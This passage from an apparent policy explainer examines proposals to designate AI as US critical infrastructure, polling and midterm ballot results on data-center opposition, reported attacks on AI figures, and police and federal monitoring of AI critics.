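| Classify AI systems by risk | CISA and the standards agency NIST | Learn whether they count as part of the sector |
| Audit data centers and set baselines | Congress, CISA and the federal AI standards center | Accept audits and enforceable standards |
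| Fund security research | Congress, through the Pentagon's research agency | Buy better security technology |

ARI's recommendation on intelligence estimates is the closest to Boguslaw's accusation. ARI wants the intelligence agencies to assess risks to the AI sector and share the results with industry "as permitted by law and regulation". An estimate is an analyst's judgment about a country, a group or a trend, so it would not normally be a file on one person.

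But the FBI and part of Homeland Security belong to the intelligence community, and ARI didn't restrict the estimates to foreign threats. If those agencies consider "anti-tech extremism" a risk to AI, they could write an estimate on it and send it to the companies. The phrase about the law keeps existing limits in place without adding any. ARI could remove most of this concern, with almost no loss to its report, by asking for estimates only on foreign governments and criminal hackers.

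Local opponents of data centers have a more concrete reason to object to the recommendation on permits. The lead agency would coordinate financing and use of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defense, and would speed up construction through "streamlined permitting". Opponents of large projects often rely on comment periods and environmental reviews for time to find a lawyer, raise money and persuade officials, and a faster process would leave them less time.

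How much critics would lose depends on who issues the permit. American Security Project, which also wants faster permitting, wrote that federal laws cannot replace local zoning approvals or set binding deadlines for state decisions, so a county board could still reject a data center. Critics would lose more when a project needs a federal permit, for instance because it affects wetlands or uses federal land. Designation could weaken critics in this way without anyone collecting their names, and ARI's report supports this worry far more directly than the one about surveillance.

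### Is ARI an industry group?

The recommendations alone suggest a mixed answer, because a trade association might well have asked for money, permits and intelligence, but probably not for audits and enforceable standards.

Asking for rules doesn't prove independence, though. Large companies sometimes support regulation that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, and a frontier lab that already spends heavily on security might not mind a federal baseline.

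ARI's leadership has a link to Anthropic. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, co-founded ARI and has served as its president. He and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman, also set up Public First Action, a political group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving the group $20 million.

That money went to a different organization, and it is unclear whether any AI company funds ARI itself. But calling ARI only a "nonprofit" leaves out relevant context, especially since Boguslaw had accused Anthropic of monitoring activists two months before his November article.

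Leading the Future fits the ordinary meaning of "AI industry group" much better. It is a political fund that has raised more than $100 million, and its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It has campaigned against the kind of state AI laws that Carson's side tends to support. The AI industry is divided over regulation, and ARI is closer to the faction that accepts more of it. Boguslaw's label "AI advocacy organization" is fairer to ARI than his other label, which he would need evidence about ARI's donors to justify.

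Lobbying records could help only somewhat, because federal law makes lobbyists disclose their clients, their spending and the subjects they discussed, but not what they asked for. A form that listed "critical infrastructure" would show that a lab had raised the subject, but not whether it supported designation, opposed it, or was worried about protesters.

### Others who support designation

The closest thing to industry support came at a House Homeland Security subcommittee hearing on 29 April 2026, described in CyberScoop's *Congress, industry ponder government posture for protecting data centers*. Robert Mayer of USTelecom, a telecommunications trade association, said there would be a benefit in having data centers work together as "a unique coordinating council". Samuel Visner, who chairs the space industry's information-sharing center, said it was absolutely necessary to treat data centers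 as critical infrastructure.

Montgomery suggested a joint sector for data centers and cloud computing because the same companies own much of both. He seems to have given the idea less priority than Mayer or Visner did. In his written testimony, he asked Congress to make space the seventeenth sector, but asked only that CISA explain where data centers fit in the current system.

At the hearing, Scott Algeier, who runs the IT industry's information-sharing center, took no position on a new sector but said that data centers "are integrated already into the critical infrastructure discussions". His center had set up a special group for data centers. If that group works well, it weakens the claim that the industry has nowhere to exchange warnings.

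Others have used similar language without clearly asking for the legal status. ARI cites an April article from the World Economic Forum whose headline calls for AI infrastructure to be treated as critical infrastructure. American Security Project cites a May article by the US Chamber of Commerce Foundation called "AI as Critical Infrastructure", but uses it as evidence that emergency managers rely on AI. A business group may call its members' products critical simply to praise them.

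Hayden told CyberScoop that the cloud industry had also argued for a designation, so cloud computing may be the best place to look for demand from the companies themselves. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have 63 percent of the cloud market, and all three develop AI models or run them for others. Hayden did not say which companies had argued for it. If one of the three did, at least one AI company wanted this status before ARI published anything, and it may have left records of its reasons.

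### The evidence for urgency

Both think tanks rely heavily on Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers. On 1 March 2026, during Iran's war with the United States and Israel, Iranian drones struck two of the company's data centers in the United Arab Emirates and a third in Bahrain. The American Security Project calls this the first publicly confirmed military attack on data centers capable of running AI. Iran said it wanted to learn the data centers' role in supporting its enemy's military and intelligence work.

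Montgomery's testimony covers two of the attacks. He said one caused no substantial disruption, but the other left millions of people in Dubai and Abu Dhabi unable to use transport, food delivery and financial services. That disruption supports ARI's claim that losing a data center can do debilitating harm.

The threat of cyberattacks is a better argument for designating AI as critical infrastructure than the threat of drones. The critical infrastructure system covers facilities in the United States, and CISA has no way to stop a drone over the Persian Gulf. American Security Project itself points out that no legal framework defines the US government's obligations to American-linked data centers abroad, and adding a seventeenth sector at home would not create one. Montgomery expects Russia and China to use cyberattacks rather than missiles against the US homeland, and CISA could help with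 cyberattacks.

Better domestic evidence comes from an accident in October 2025, when a fault in the system that translates website names into addresses disrupted one of Amazon's cloud regions. The failure spread to Delta, AT&T, Venmo, Zoom and several banks, and may have cost the global economy billions of dollars in less than a day. Montgomery called it a simple misconfiguration and argued that sabotage would have caused more damage and a longer outage.

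The outages of November 2026 came too late for either report to cover, but Boguslaw brought them into the debate. The Associated Press reported failures at Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency between 11 and 17 November, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration that caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The government and the companies said they had no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the failures.

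Microsoft said that AI did not cause its outage, but the director of national intelligence described an indirect link to AI at the National Security Agency, where staff had been hurrying to patch flaws that AI had discovered. The outages show how much harm a technical failure can do, but they had no known attacker. Nobody has connected the outages, the Amazon fault or the Iranian strikes to opponents of AI, so the main evidence for urgency does not support the idea that critics are the problem.

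### Doubts about the plan

Hayden's warning about a turf war and Kolasky's complaint about uneven sectors concern how designation would work, and neither man opposes it in principle. Kolasky told CyberScoop that he expects the government to eventually designate data center operators and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. He is unsure whether the new ANCHOR-CI councils will improve on the old ones.

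CISA, ARI's choice of lead agency, may be unable to take on the work, though the argument for choosing it is good in principle. Maksimov told CyberScoop that CISA makes the most sense because of its legal mission, its experience with other sectors and its ability to coordinate across the whole government.

According to Montgomery, CISA itself found that 40 percent of the posts in some of its key mission areas were vacant. The White House had proposed cutting the agency's funding by another $707 million in 2027, and the proposal would remove 65 percent of the money for working with outside partners such as companies. The agency had gone 15 months without a Senate-confirmed director. Its latest public plan for the communications sector dated from 2015, before modern chatbots existed.

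Giving AI to an agency in this condition could create a sector that exists mainly in name. It could also affect critics in a way that ARI presumably doesn't intend, because a data center operator who can't get help from CISA will look elsewhere, most obviously to the FBI. Cyber professionals said in April that the bureau had already increased its outreach to data center owners about physical and digital threats, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Emerge as Vulnerable Targets* (2026). The FBI didn't need a designation to do this. People who fear contact between AI companies and law enforcement might therefore have reason to want a stronger CISA, because it has no power to investigate anyone.

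A rival approach starts from the danger AI poses to other people. In *The president has called for AI leadership. Here's the mission*, Cilluffo and Sellers (2026) proposed an "AI Assurance Compact" between AI developers, the government and infrastructure operators. It would place independent evaluators inside frontier labs and let authorities halt work that the labs could not show to be safe. Frank Cilluffo had earlier campaigned for space to be designated a critical infrastructure sector, so he does not oppose designation in general. He and Nick Sellers wrote that it matters less who takes responsibility for AI than whether they have clear objectives and authority.

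Their plan would also involve sharing some information about people, because they want AI providers to warn one another about malicious users so that someone banned from one service can't move to the next. That could mean exchanging details of individual accounts, and a careless definition of "malicious" would create a risk similar to the one Boguslaw described, even without a new critical infrastructure sector.

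### Where the administration stands

By early December 2026, the Trump administration had not designated AI as critical infrastructure, and it does not appear to have said publicly whether it wants to. Its officials' statements suggest that adding a new sector is not a priority.

They talk about AI mainly as a tool for defending infrastructure. Starks (2026) reported in *US is looking to weave AI into critical infrastructure for cybersecurity* that the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said on 29 September that the government was working to get AI models into other sectors as quickly as possible so that operators could use them to secure their systems. He did not propose making AI a sector of its own. Later that day he attended a White House lunch with technology executives, where the expected topics included whether AI needs binding rules. President Trump and the Speaker of the House,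 Mike Johnson, had favored voluntary measures, so they are unlikely to support the enforceable standards in ARI's plan.

CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, has shown little attachment to sectors. He said the agency was starting to move away from broad categories and toward the "crown jewels", the systems whose loss would do the most harm, according to GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*. Under that approach, CISA could give a very important data center extra attention without doing the same for the rest of the AI industry. CyberScoop reported that in March he also advised agencies not to stick rigidly to the official designations of who leads which sector. He has been more interested in an information-sharing center for AI, and CyberScoop reported in February that he had discussed plans for one.

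The turf war that Hayden predicted had arguably begun before ARI published its report. Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) reported that in May officials were fighting over whether the Commerce Department or another part of government should test advanced models. A month later, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described a clash between Cairncross and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who was worried about what Anthropic's Mythos model could do to the financial system. A memorandum on AI would have to name a lead agency, which would force the president to choose between some of these people.

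CISA has not been winning these contests. The president's staff left it off the White House's AI task force, which experts told Geller could make it harder for the group to work with infrastructure operators. ARI is nevertheless asking the president to give CISA the lead on AI.

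## How many people oppose AI and data centers, and how much violence has there been?

About half of US adults are more worried than excited about AI, and around two-thirds do not want a data center built near them. These are separate opinions, and opposition to a nearby data center often has more to do with electricity bills than with AI. Boguslaw conflates the two in remarking that the midterm results make critics of AI models a majority of the country. Violence by opponents is rare, with few serious incidents on the public record. By comparison, Americans cast about 190,000 votes to restrict data centers on a single day in November 2026.

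### Distrust of AI

The best long-running measure comes from Pew Research Center (2026), which has asked since 2021 how the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel. In its late June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, 52 percent said they were more concerned than excited, 37 percent felt both equally, and 9 percent were more excited. About half or more of every age group were more concerned than excited.

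The concerned share rose from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023 and has stayed between 50 and 52 percent since, a flatter trend than the news coverage of 2026 might suggest. Over the whole period, the excited share fell by half, from 18 to 9 percent.

Concern is a weak form of criticism, since a person can worry about AI and still use a chatbot every day. The question also doesn't refer to AI companies, so the answers don't measure how many people distrust OpenAI or Anthropic in particular.

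The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,320 adult citizens between 16 June and 19 July. In its *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026), 68 percent said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. Most AI companies would rather avoid stricter regulation, but some AI executives have also asked for regulation, so people who gave this answer don't necessarily oppose the industry.

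### Opposition to a data center nearby

Opinion on data centers changed much faster. In the same Annenberg survey, 61 percent opposed building new ones in their area, up from 49 percent four months earlier. The share who wanted more regulation of AI didn't change. If growing dislike of AI were behind the opposition to data centers, that share should have risen too. This is only one pair of surveys, but it suggests that people were reacting to something about the data centers themselves.

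In a Pew survey of 10,548 adults between 20 July and 9 August, 54 percent said data centers were mostly bad for the environment, up from 39 percent in January (Kennedy, 2026, *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative*). Half said they were mostly bad for home energy costs, up from 38 percent, and 49 percent said the same about the quality of life of people nearby, up from 30 percent. Far fewer thought data centers were bad for local jobs (24 percent) or local tax revenue (21 percent), the benefits that developers usually promise, but those shares had risen too.

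Other pollsters asked directly about a data center in the respondent's own area or community:

- Jones (2026), in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, reported for Gallup that 48 percent were strongly opposed, so much of the opposition is more than a mild preference.
- Survey researchers at the University of Massachusetts found majorities against in both parties, 76 percent of Democrats and 52 percent of Republicans. They described the results in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026).
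- YouGov's *Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose data center construction in their community* (2026) also covered the national question. 51 percent said building new data centers was bad for the country and 20 percent said it was good.
- CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found big majorities against in every Senate battleground state.
- Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* came out almost three weeks after the election.

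In *Data Center Doldrums* (2026), pollster Alex Lundry collected the election day figures from several news organizations. Lundry also tracked every local vote on data centers.

| Poll | When (2026) | Who answered | Opposed to one locally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, reported by Jones | Published in May | US adults | 70% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June to July | 1,320 adult citizens | 61% |
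| University of Massachusetts, in Talking Points Memo | August | 1,000 adults | 65% |
| YouGov | Late August | US adults | Nearly two-thirds |
| NBC exit poll, reported by Lundry | 3 November | Voters | 76% |
| CBS exit poll, reported by Lundry | 3 November | Voters | 76% |
| Rasmussen Reports | Published 23 November | Voters | 57% |

The gap between 57 and 76 percent within one month is too large to be a change in public opinion and more likely comes from differences in the polls' methods. The figure was above 50 percent in every poll in the table.

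New Jersey voters are more likely to oppose data centers closer to home. Lundry reported that in a Stockton University poll, they split 40 to 40 on data centers nationally, while 52 percent opposed them in New Jersey and 65 percent in their own town. Roughly a quarter of those voters, then, objected to a data center in their town but not to data centers in general. People feel the same way about landfills and prisons, so local opposition alone doesn't make someone a critic of data centers in general.

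Some of this opinion may also be weakly held, and a campaign by either side could still change it. CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (2026) reported that few people in its June poll said they knew a lot about data centers.

### Did the midterms turn on AI?

Local ballot measures give Boguslaw his best evidence. Lundry counted 47 measures on the 3 November ballot in 10 states, and the side that wanted to restrict data centers won 46. Writing for the election reference site Ballotpedia, Bonatesta (2026) counted 40 wins out of 41 in *Voters favored limiting data center development*. The totals differ partly because Lundry included seven temporary halts in Maine and Ballotpedia listed three. In both counts, the only loss was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for large industrial projects.

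Voters in three places opposed data centers by wide margins. Residents of Wilmington, Ohio, overturned four rezonings by about 80 percent. Morgan County, Illinois, voted 88 percent for restrictions, and Alhambra, California, a city of 80,000, voted 83 percent to keep its ban.

But these were small places. All 47 measures together drew about 260,000 votes, and 73 percent went to the restricting side, which gives the figure of 190,000. Somewhat fewer people cast those votes, since each voter in Wilmington could vote four times. By comparison, more than 100 million Americans voted in each of the previous two midterms. The towns were also far from a random sample, because data center measures usually get onto the ballot where a developer has proposed a data center and residents are already angry about it.

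Voters also supported restrictions more when the question was concrete. The restricting side averaged 81 percent on measures about whether people wanted data centers, but only 51 percent on procedural rules that never mentioned them. If voters were rebelling against AI in general, the procedural measures would presumably have done better.

### The races for higher office

PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that most voters chose among candidates rather than voting on a data center measure. Mansoor's *Blue Tsunami’s Clearest Takeaway* (2026) reported that the Democrats who took over the governorships of Georgia, Ohio and Texas had all promised to pause new data center construction. In Ohio's Senate race, Sherrod Brown ran ads calling his opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers"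 and won by about five points. Ruddock's *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (2026) noted that James Talarico, who won a Senate seat in Texas, wanted to end the state's sales tax exemption for data centers.

The promises were about construction, taxes and power bills. A governor's pause on data centers doesn't limit what an AI model may do, and a voter could support the pause without having a view on AI.

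The polls don't settle whether the issue won those races. In the NBC exit poll, 56 percent said that AI and data centers were a "crucial" or "major" factor in their choice of a candidate for Congress. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) relied on that number and on the local measures. The AP Voter Poll, which PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) described as a survey of about 80,000 voters, found that about one in four called AI data centers "crucial". But when the polling firm TrueDot.ai asked 1,952 registered voters in late October to name the most important issue in their vote, only 3 percent chose data centers. OpenAI paid for that poll, which is a reason for suspicion, but in NBC's October poll, 3 percent also chose data centers as the most important issue facing the country.

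An experiment by TrueDot explains much of the gap. TrueDot split its sample at random into two halves. It asked one half how much the candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57 percent said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. Of everyone in that half, 33 percent said data centers had influenced their vote. Many people will say an issue had some influence if the question assumes it did. The NBC figure of 56 percent, as Lundry presents it, seems to come from a question more like the first version than the second.

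Other issues mattered more to voters than data centers. In the NBC exit poll, 90 percent called government corruption a crucial or major factor, and 89 percent said the same of the cost of living. The war in Iran and immigration enforcement also came well ahead. Lundry thinks the election was about affordability, and that data centers were the part of that issue people could see and vote against.

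When TrueDot asked voters about their worries, the most common answer was higher electricity bills, at 23 percent. AI harms and strain on the power grid tied at 15 percent, followed by water use at 13 percent. Only the AI harms category describes criticism of AI itself.

Party votes are an even poorer guide to opinion on AI. CBS found that most people who opposed a local data center voted for Democrats, but most Republicans also opposed one and still voted for Republicans. Reason, despite its headline, conceded that Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. It suggested that Republicans had turned against data centers too, so the issue no longer distinguished the parties. This is plausible, and it makes the results even harder to interpret.

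The midterms do not support Boguslaw's claim. The polls support something close to it, since a bare majority is more concerned than excited about AI and two-thirds want more regulation. But a majority are "critics of AI models" only if the term includes everyone who feels uneasy about AI.

### Local groups and street protests

People who organize are the ones who might attract attention. Boguslaw wrote in August that hundreds of grassroots groups had formed to curb data center construction and limit AI's harms. Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of their members.

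Opponents' reasons are mostly local. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists water and electricity demand, land use, and noise from cooling systems and generators. When the Massachusetts researchers asked opponents to give their reasons in their own words, 28 percent mentioned environmental damage and 15 percent mentioned quality of life. Supporters say the projects bring jobs, investment and property tax revenue.

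Many opponents are also angry about who gets to decide. In TrueDot's poll, 28 percent said "politicians aren't listening" had affected their vote, compared with 23 percent who named the facilities themselves. Matthew Rodriguez, who co-founded a community group in El Paso, told Ruddock that rural Texans saw the same officials closing schools for lack of money and "giving billions to data centers".

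Opponents usually rely on petitions, zoning hearings and votes, and these work. After Wilmington's city council rezoned about 546 acres, residents gathered enough signatures to force a vote, and the developer's deal reportedly collapsed months before the vote. Voters in Ashville, Ohio, overturned their village's agreement with EdgeConneX for two data centers and a gas plant. Ballotpedia's list of measures for November includes five full bans and twelve partial ones. Voters had sided against data centers in all six local measures earlier in the year. More votes were due in December in Clarksville, Arkansas, and Mandan, North Dakota.

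Data Center Watch, a project of the security firm 10a Labs, estimated that local opposition blocked $18 billion worth of US data center projects between May 2024 and March 2025 and delayed another $46 billion worth. Most of the rise in opposition that Pew and Annenberg measured came after that period.

Street protests against AI companies are much smaller than protests against data centers and draw a somewhat different crowd. In March 2026 a couple of hundred people marched between the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to ask for a pause in the development of more powerful models. They were concerned about the technology itself, and many would presumably object even to a frontier model trained in a desert with free solar power. The protest outside Nasdaq on 19 November targeted Anthropic's stock market listing. Protests against data centers and protests against AI sometimes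 overlap at industry events. *The GOP Wasn’t the Only Midterms Loser* (Arria, 2026) includes a photograph of a demonstration against data centers outside an industry conference in Austin in September.

### Attacks and threats

At least three serious incidents in the United States between November 2025 and April 2026 had some connection to opposition to AI or data centers. This count excludes Iran's strikes on data centers in the Gulf.

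In November 2025 OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside their offices after a reported threat from a former member of Stop AI, a group that blockades AI companies. No attack followed. Stop AI said it had already expelled him for assaulting another member and had warned the police because he had renounced nonviolence.

In early April 2026, someone fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis city councilor who had supported a data center, and left a note that read "No Data Centers". Nobody was hurt. The target was a local politician, so better protection for AI companies would not have prevented the shooting.

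A few days later a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and then, according to police, threatened to burn down the company's headquarters. Police arrested a 20-year-old from Texas, and prosecutors charged him with attempted murder and other crimes. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development, condemned the attack and said the suspect had posted in its public chat server but had no role in the organization.

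There may well have been other cases, especially in the second half of 2026, when data centers became a national issue. The American Security Project mentioned homemade explosives, which would be a different kind of sabotage from anything in these three cases, but they are hard to count without a date, a place and a criminal charge. Companies also receive threats that they never make public.

Nonviolent lawbreaking should be counted separately from violence. Police have arrested Stop AI members for blocking OpenAI's doors, which is an offense but far less serious than arson. Including those arrests in a total for "anti-AI crime" would make the movement look more dangerous than it is.

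### Two ways to read the numbers

If the three known incidents were a severe undercount and there were actually 100 violent offenders, there would be one offender for every 1,900 of the 190,000 votes to restrict data centers. About 140 million adults, or 52 percent, are mainly concerned about AI, which would make the ratio one in 1.4 million. Voting and worrying are easier than protesting, so neither figure gives the rate of violence among activists, which can't be calculated without a count of activists.

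A company's head of security would measure the risk against the number of likely targets, not the number of critics. Only a few dozen people are publicly identified with the leading AI companies, and one of them has had a firebomb thrown at his house. The risk to each of them is high, even if the average critic is peaceful, and an employer that ignored it would be negligent. Its security staff need to know who has made threats, who has turned up at an executive's home, and when a large crowd is due outside the office. Security professionals call this work protective intelligence. They can also fairly argue that an attacker may never announce his plans, so a company that waits for an explicit threat may act too late.

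Knowing that someone opposes AI hardly helps to identify an attacker. A screening method that caught 99 of the 100 offenders and wrongly flagged only 1 percent of everyone else would be far better than any that exists. If it were applied to 190,000 opponents of data centers, it would flag those 99 offenders and about 1,900 harmless people, so about 95 percent of the people flagged would have done nothing. If it were applied to everyone who worries about AI, it would flag 1.4 million harmless people.

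Companies that watch whole groups could also lose their best source of warnings. In the OpenAI case, members of Stop AI noticed that one of them had become dangerous and, by the group's account, went to the police. Activists who believe that the police and the companies keep files on all of them will be slower to report someone.

Both arguments are sound, and they conflict less than they seem to because they justify different responses. The attacks are a good reason to investigate people who threaten, stalk or plan to hurt someone, including early signs of it, but a very poor reason to collect the names of people who sign a petition in Wilmington. Cases between these are harder, such as an activist who posts an executive's home address and calls for a peaceful protest there. A security team has reason to look into that post, and the executive's family has reason to be frightened, even if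 everyone who turns up is peaceful.

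## What do US agencies and police already collect on critics of AI?

US police and federal agencies already collect what critics of AI post online, and some follow public meetings about data centers. They share what they find with one another in threat reports, which warn officers but don't order them to act. A presidential memorandum on domestic terrorism and a Justice Department notice on foreign agents have much more force, but neither appears to mention AI. The claim that the government is going after AI's critics mostly comes from reading the threat reports and these two documents together.

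| Document | Date | Who issued it | Does it mention opposition to AI? | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on "anti-tech extremism" | Made public May 2026 | Homeland Security, FBI, police and fusion centers | Yes | Warns officers |
| Philadelphia bulletin | 4 December 2025 | Fusion center in the city's police department | Yes | Warns officers |
| Memorandum NSPM-7 | 25 September 2025 | President Trump | No | Directs agencies to investigate and prosecute |
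| Notice on foreign agents | 16 September 2026 | Justice Department | Apparently not | Warns the public of prosecution |

### The reports on "anti-tech extremism"

The largest body of evidence is a set of more than 1,000 pages that Boguslaw reviewed for WIRED. According to the Miami Herald, the pages came from public records requests. That means the agencies released them, so there is little reason to doubt that they are genuine.

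The most alarming passage in the reports came from New York City's police rather than a federal agency. Gizmodo's *The Feds and Law Enforcement Are Worried AI Backlash Could Turn Into…* quoted a report by the force's New York Intelligence and Counterterrorism Bureau. The bureau predicted that AI could cause enough chaos over the next five years to "fuel large-scale protests that devolve into civil unrest" and violence by anti-tech extremists, especially in large cities. That is a reasonable guess for a big city's police to make, but it treats protest as an early stage of violence, which gives officers who accept that view a reason to take an interest in any protest.

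The category covers very different people. The New York bureau discussed the criminal case against Ziz LaSota, who is said to lead a group with extreme views about AI. Investigators have linked the group to several killings. Officers there had serious crimes to investigate, but the killings were not attacks on AI companies, and the victims included a landlord and a Border Patrol agent. Several fusion centers, meanwhile, followed town halls and budget committee meetings where residents complained about data centers.

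Police can monitor a public meeting without suspecting a crime, since anyone can walk in, and they may have a good reason to be there. After the shooting at the Indianapolis councilor's home, a council about to vote on a data center might well want an officer in the room. But a fusion center writes and distributes reports rather than guarding meetings, and a report that lists the people who spoke at a hearing is much more intrusive than one that gives only the time and place.

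WIRED noted that the term "anti-tech violent extremism" does not appear in any public FBI or DHS report on domestic extremism. Without a published definition, people outside the agencies can't check whether the term requires violence, a threat of violence or only strong dislike of technology.

The FBI told Gizmodo that it investigates people "who commit or intend to commit violence and criminal activity" that breaks federal law or threatens national security. In that statement, the FBI did not deny that it uses the category or receives reports on people who have done nothing illegal. DHS and the New York bureau did not immediately reply to Gizmodo.

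*Anti-Tech Extremism Worries the Same Federal Government That's Been Fueling Anti-Tech Extremism* (Brown, 2026), published in Reason, argues that the agencies helped to create the problem.

### The Philadelphia bulletin

A bulletin from Philadelphia shows in more detail how analysts come to treat online comments as a threat. The Delaware Valley Intelligence Center, a fusion center inside the Philadelphia Police Department, produced it in December 2025. The Intercept obtained the bulletin and published it in June 2026 in an article by Sledge and Biddle (2026), *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI*.

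The center wrote that "domestic violent extremists" were "likely interested in targeting" AI data centers. US agencies use that term for people who would use violence for political ends without direction from a foreign terrorist group. The analysts were referring to a wide range of extremists, from white supremacists to anarchists. They also named three planned data centers in the region as possible protest sites.

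The analysts had little evidence for their warning about data centers. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philly police said anti-AI posts on social media suggest data centers could…* (2026) reported that the section on data centers took up about three pages of a 13-page bulletin and listed no author. The analysts relied on online news articles, a journal article and DHS reports on publicly available information. They had "medium confidence" that data centers in the region could face physical or cyber threats, but acknowledged having no specific information about plans to attack one.

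Some of the posts they cited deserved attention. Users of several websites, including a local anti-capitalist blog, had discussed ways to disrupt data centers. Some wrote that they wanted to "burn down" the buildings or bring explosives to them. Most people who write such things don't mean them, but it would be hard to defend a police department that ignored a post about explosives if the author turned out to be serious.

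Other examples were much weaker. Sledge and Biddle found a Facebook meme and references to the movement against thinking machines in the science fiction novel *Dune*. Critics of AI have joked about that movement for years. An analyst who can't distinguish these jokes from the threat about explosives will produce a long list of suspects and learn very little from it.

The bulletin also told officers to treat "disruptive First Amendment activity" as an indicator of risk from violent extremists. The First Amendment protects peaceful speech and assembly, so the phrase describes lawful activity unless "disruptive" means conduct the amendment does not cover, such as blocking a road. The analysts may have meant such conduct. But the center sent the bulletin to federal, state and local police across the country through the national network of fusion centers, and an officer in another city could apply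 the phrase to a loud crowd at a zoning hearing.

The center did not need to suspect anyone of a crime to write this, because it used public posts and other agencies' reports. Whether police may lawfully keep such material is a separate question.

Sergeant Eric Gripp, a police spokesman, declined to discuss the bulletin or say whether the department was still monitoring talk about data centers. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the center's officers "routinely" analyze public information to identify threats, and that their assessments were not meant "to characterize lawful activity or constitutionally protected speech as criminal conduct". The admission in The Intercept's headline therefore comes from the bulletin, and the department made no such admission publicly. The Inquirer could not independently verify the document, but Gripp did not dispute that it was real.

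He is right that the analysts did not call protest a crime, but they did call it a sign that violence might follow, and critics of the bulletin objected to that. Paul Hetznecker, a civil rights lawyer in Philadelphia, called the bulletin "just another effort by law enforcement to demonize community opposition" to data centers.

Later events partly support the analysts. Four months after they wrote, opponents of AI did turn to violence, in the attacks in Indianapolis and on Sam Altman's house. But neither target was a data center or near Philadelphia, and nothing suggests that collecting angry posts, as the bulletin did, would have identified either attacker.

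How the information travelled is also a reason for caution. DHS collected material from public sources, the Philadelphia center used it in a bulletin, and the network carried that bulletin back to federal agencies. An analyst in Washington might then mistake a DHS report and the Philadelphia bulletin for independent warnings, although both could rest on the same few posts.

### The memorandum on domestic terrorism

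On 25 September 2025, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 7 (NSPM-7). It calls for a strategy to investigate "all participants in these criminal and terroristic conspiracies", including their organizations and funders, according to a passage quoted in Mondaq's *A New Year and a Renewed Focus on Foreign Influence Laws*. The memorandum assigns much of the work to the Joint Terrorism Task Forces, which are FBI-led teams of federal, state and local officers.

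The memorandum also names beliefs, including "anti-Americanism, anti-capitalism, and anti-Christianity" and extremism on migration, race and gender, according to Inkstick's *How Trump’s DOJ Is Targeting Anti-ICE Protesters and Leftists*. The list does not include opposition to technology.

But an opponent of AI could easily hold one of the listed beliefs. Many people dislike AI companies because they dislike large corporations, and the Philadelphia analysts took some of their examples from an anti-capitalist blog. The analysts wrote their bulletin ten weeks after Trump signed NSPM-7. There is no evidence that they were responding to it, and police had been writing similar bulletins about other movements for years. An officer who read both documents could still find a reason in NSPM-7 to look more closely at the blog.

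Talking Points Memo's *DOJ Taps Gang, Terrorism Prosecutors to Crack Down on Political Groups* reported that the Justice Department had set up a task force to implement the memorandum. The prosecutors in charge had probably used informants, conspiracy charges and live interception of communications in earlier cases against gangs and terrorists. In May 2026 Trump's counterterrorism adviser, Sebastian Gorka, released a strategy that ranks violent left-wing extremists among the top threats to the country, alongside drug cartels and Islamist terrorists.

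Prosecutors have used NSPM-7 mainly against people protesting immigration agents. Feuer, Berzon and Londoño (2026) reported in The New York Times that a senior Justice Department official, Aakash Singh, cited it in January as the basis for prosecuting demonstrators. They wrote that the memorandum widened the definition of domestic terrorism to cover relatively minor offenses, such as revealing agents' personal details.

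That example is more relevant to AI than the list of beliefs is. An activist who posts an AI executive's home address before a peaceful protest is doing something similar to what the memorandum describes. Executives aren't federal agents, and the comparison might fail in court, but a task force could use it to argue for opening a case.

### What the Justice Department's notice says

On 16 September 2026, the Justice Department published a notice about people who secretly work for foreign governments. The law firm Wiley quoted it at length that day in *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents*. According to the notice, two federal laws "impose disclosure or notification obligations" on anyone who acts in the country as an agent for a foreign government or other foreign principal. The department wrote that these obligations help stop foreign governments from using hidden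 agents or "covert funding" to "illegally influence public debate, suborn sedition, or interfere with official proceedings".

The first law, the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign principal to register and disclose the relationship. A foreign principal can be a government, party, company or private individual. The second, section 951 of title 18 of the US Code, makes it a crime to act for a foreign government without first notifying the attorney general. Wiley explained that prosecutors generally use section 951 against people who spy, gather information secretly or obtain technology for a foreign government.

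Both laws depend on a person's relationship with a foreign principal or government. FARA covers someone who acts at a foreign principal's order or request or under its control, and section 951 covers someone who agrees to work under a foreign government's direction or control. A resident of Wilmington, Ohio, who signs a petition against a data center isn't an agent of the Chinese government if nobody in China asked her to sign it, even if that government likes what she is doing. If a Chinese official secretly paid her to run the petition, she would probably have to register.

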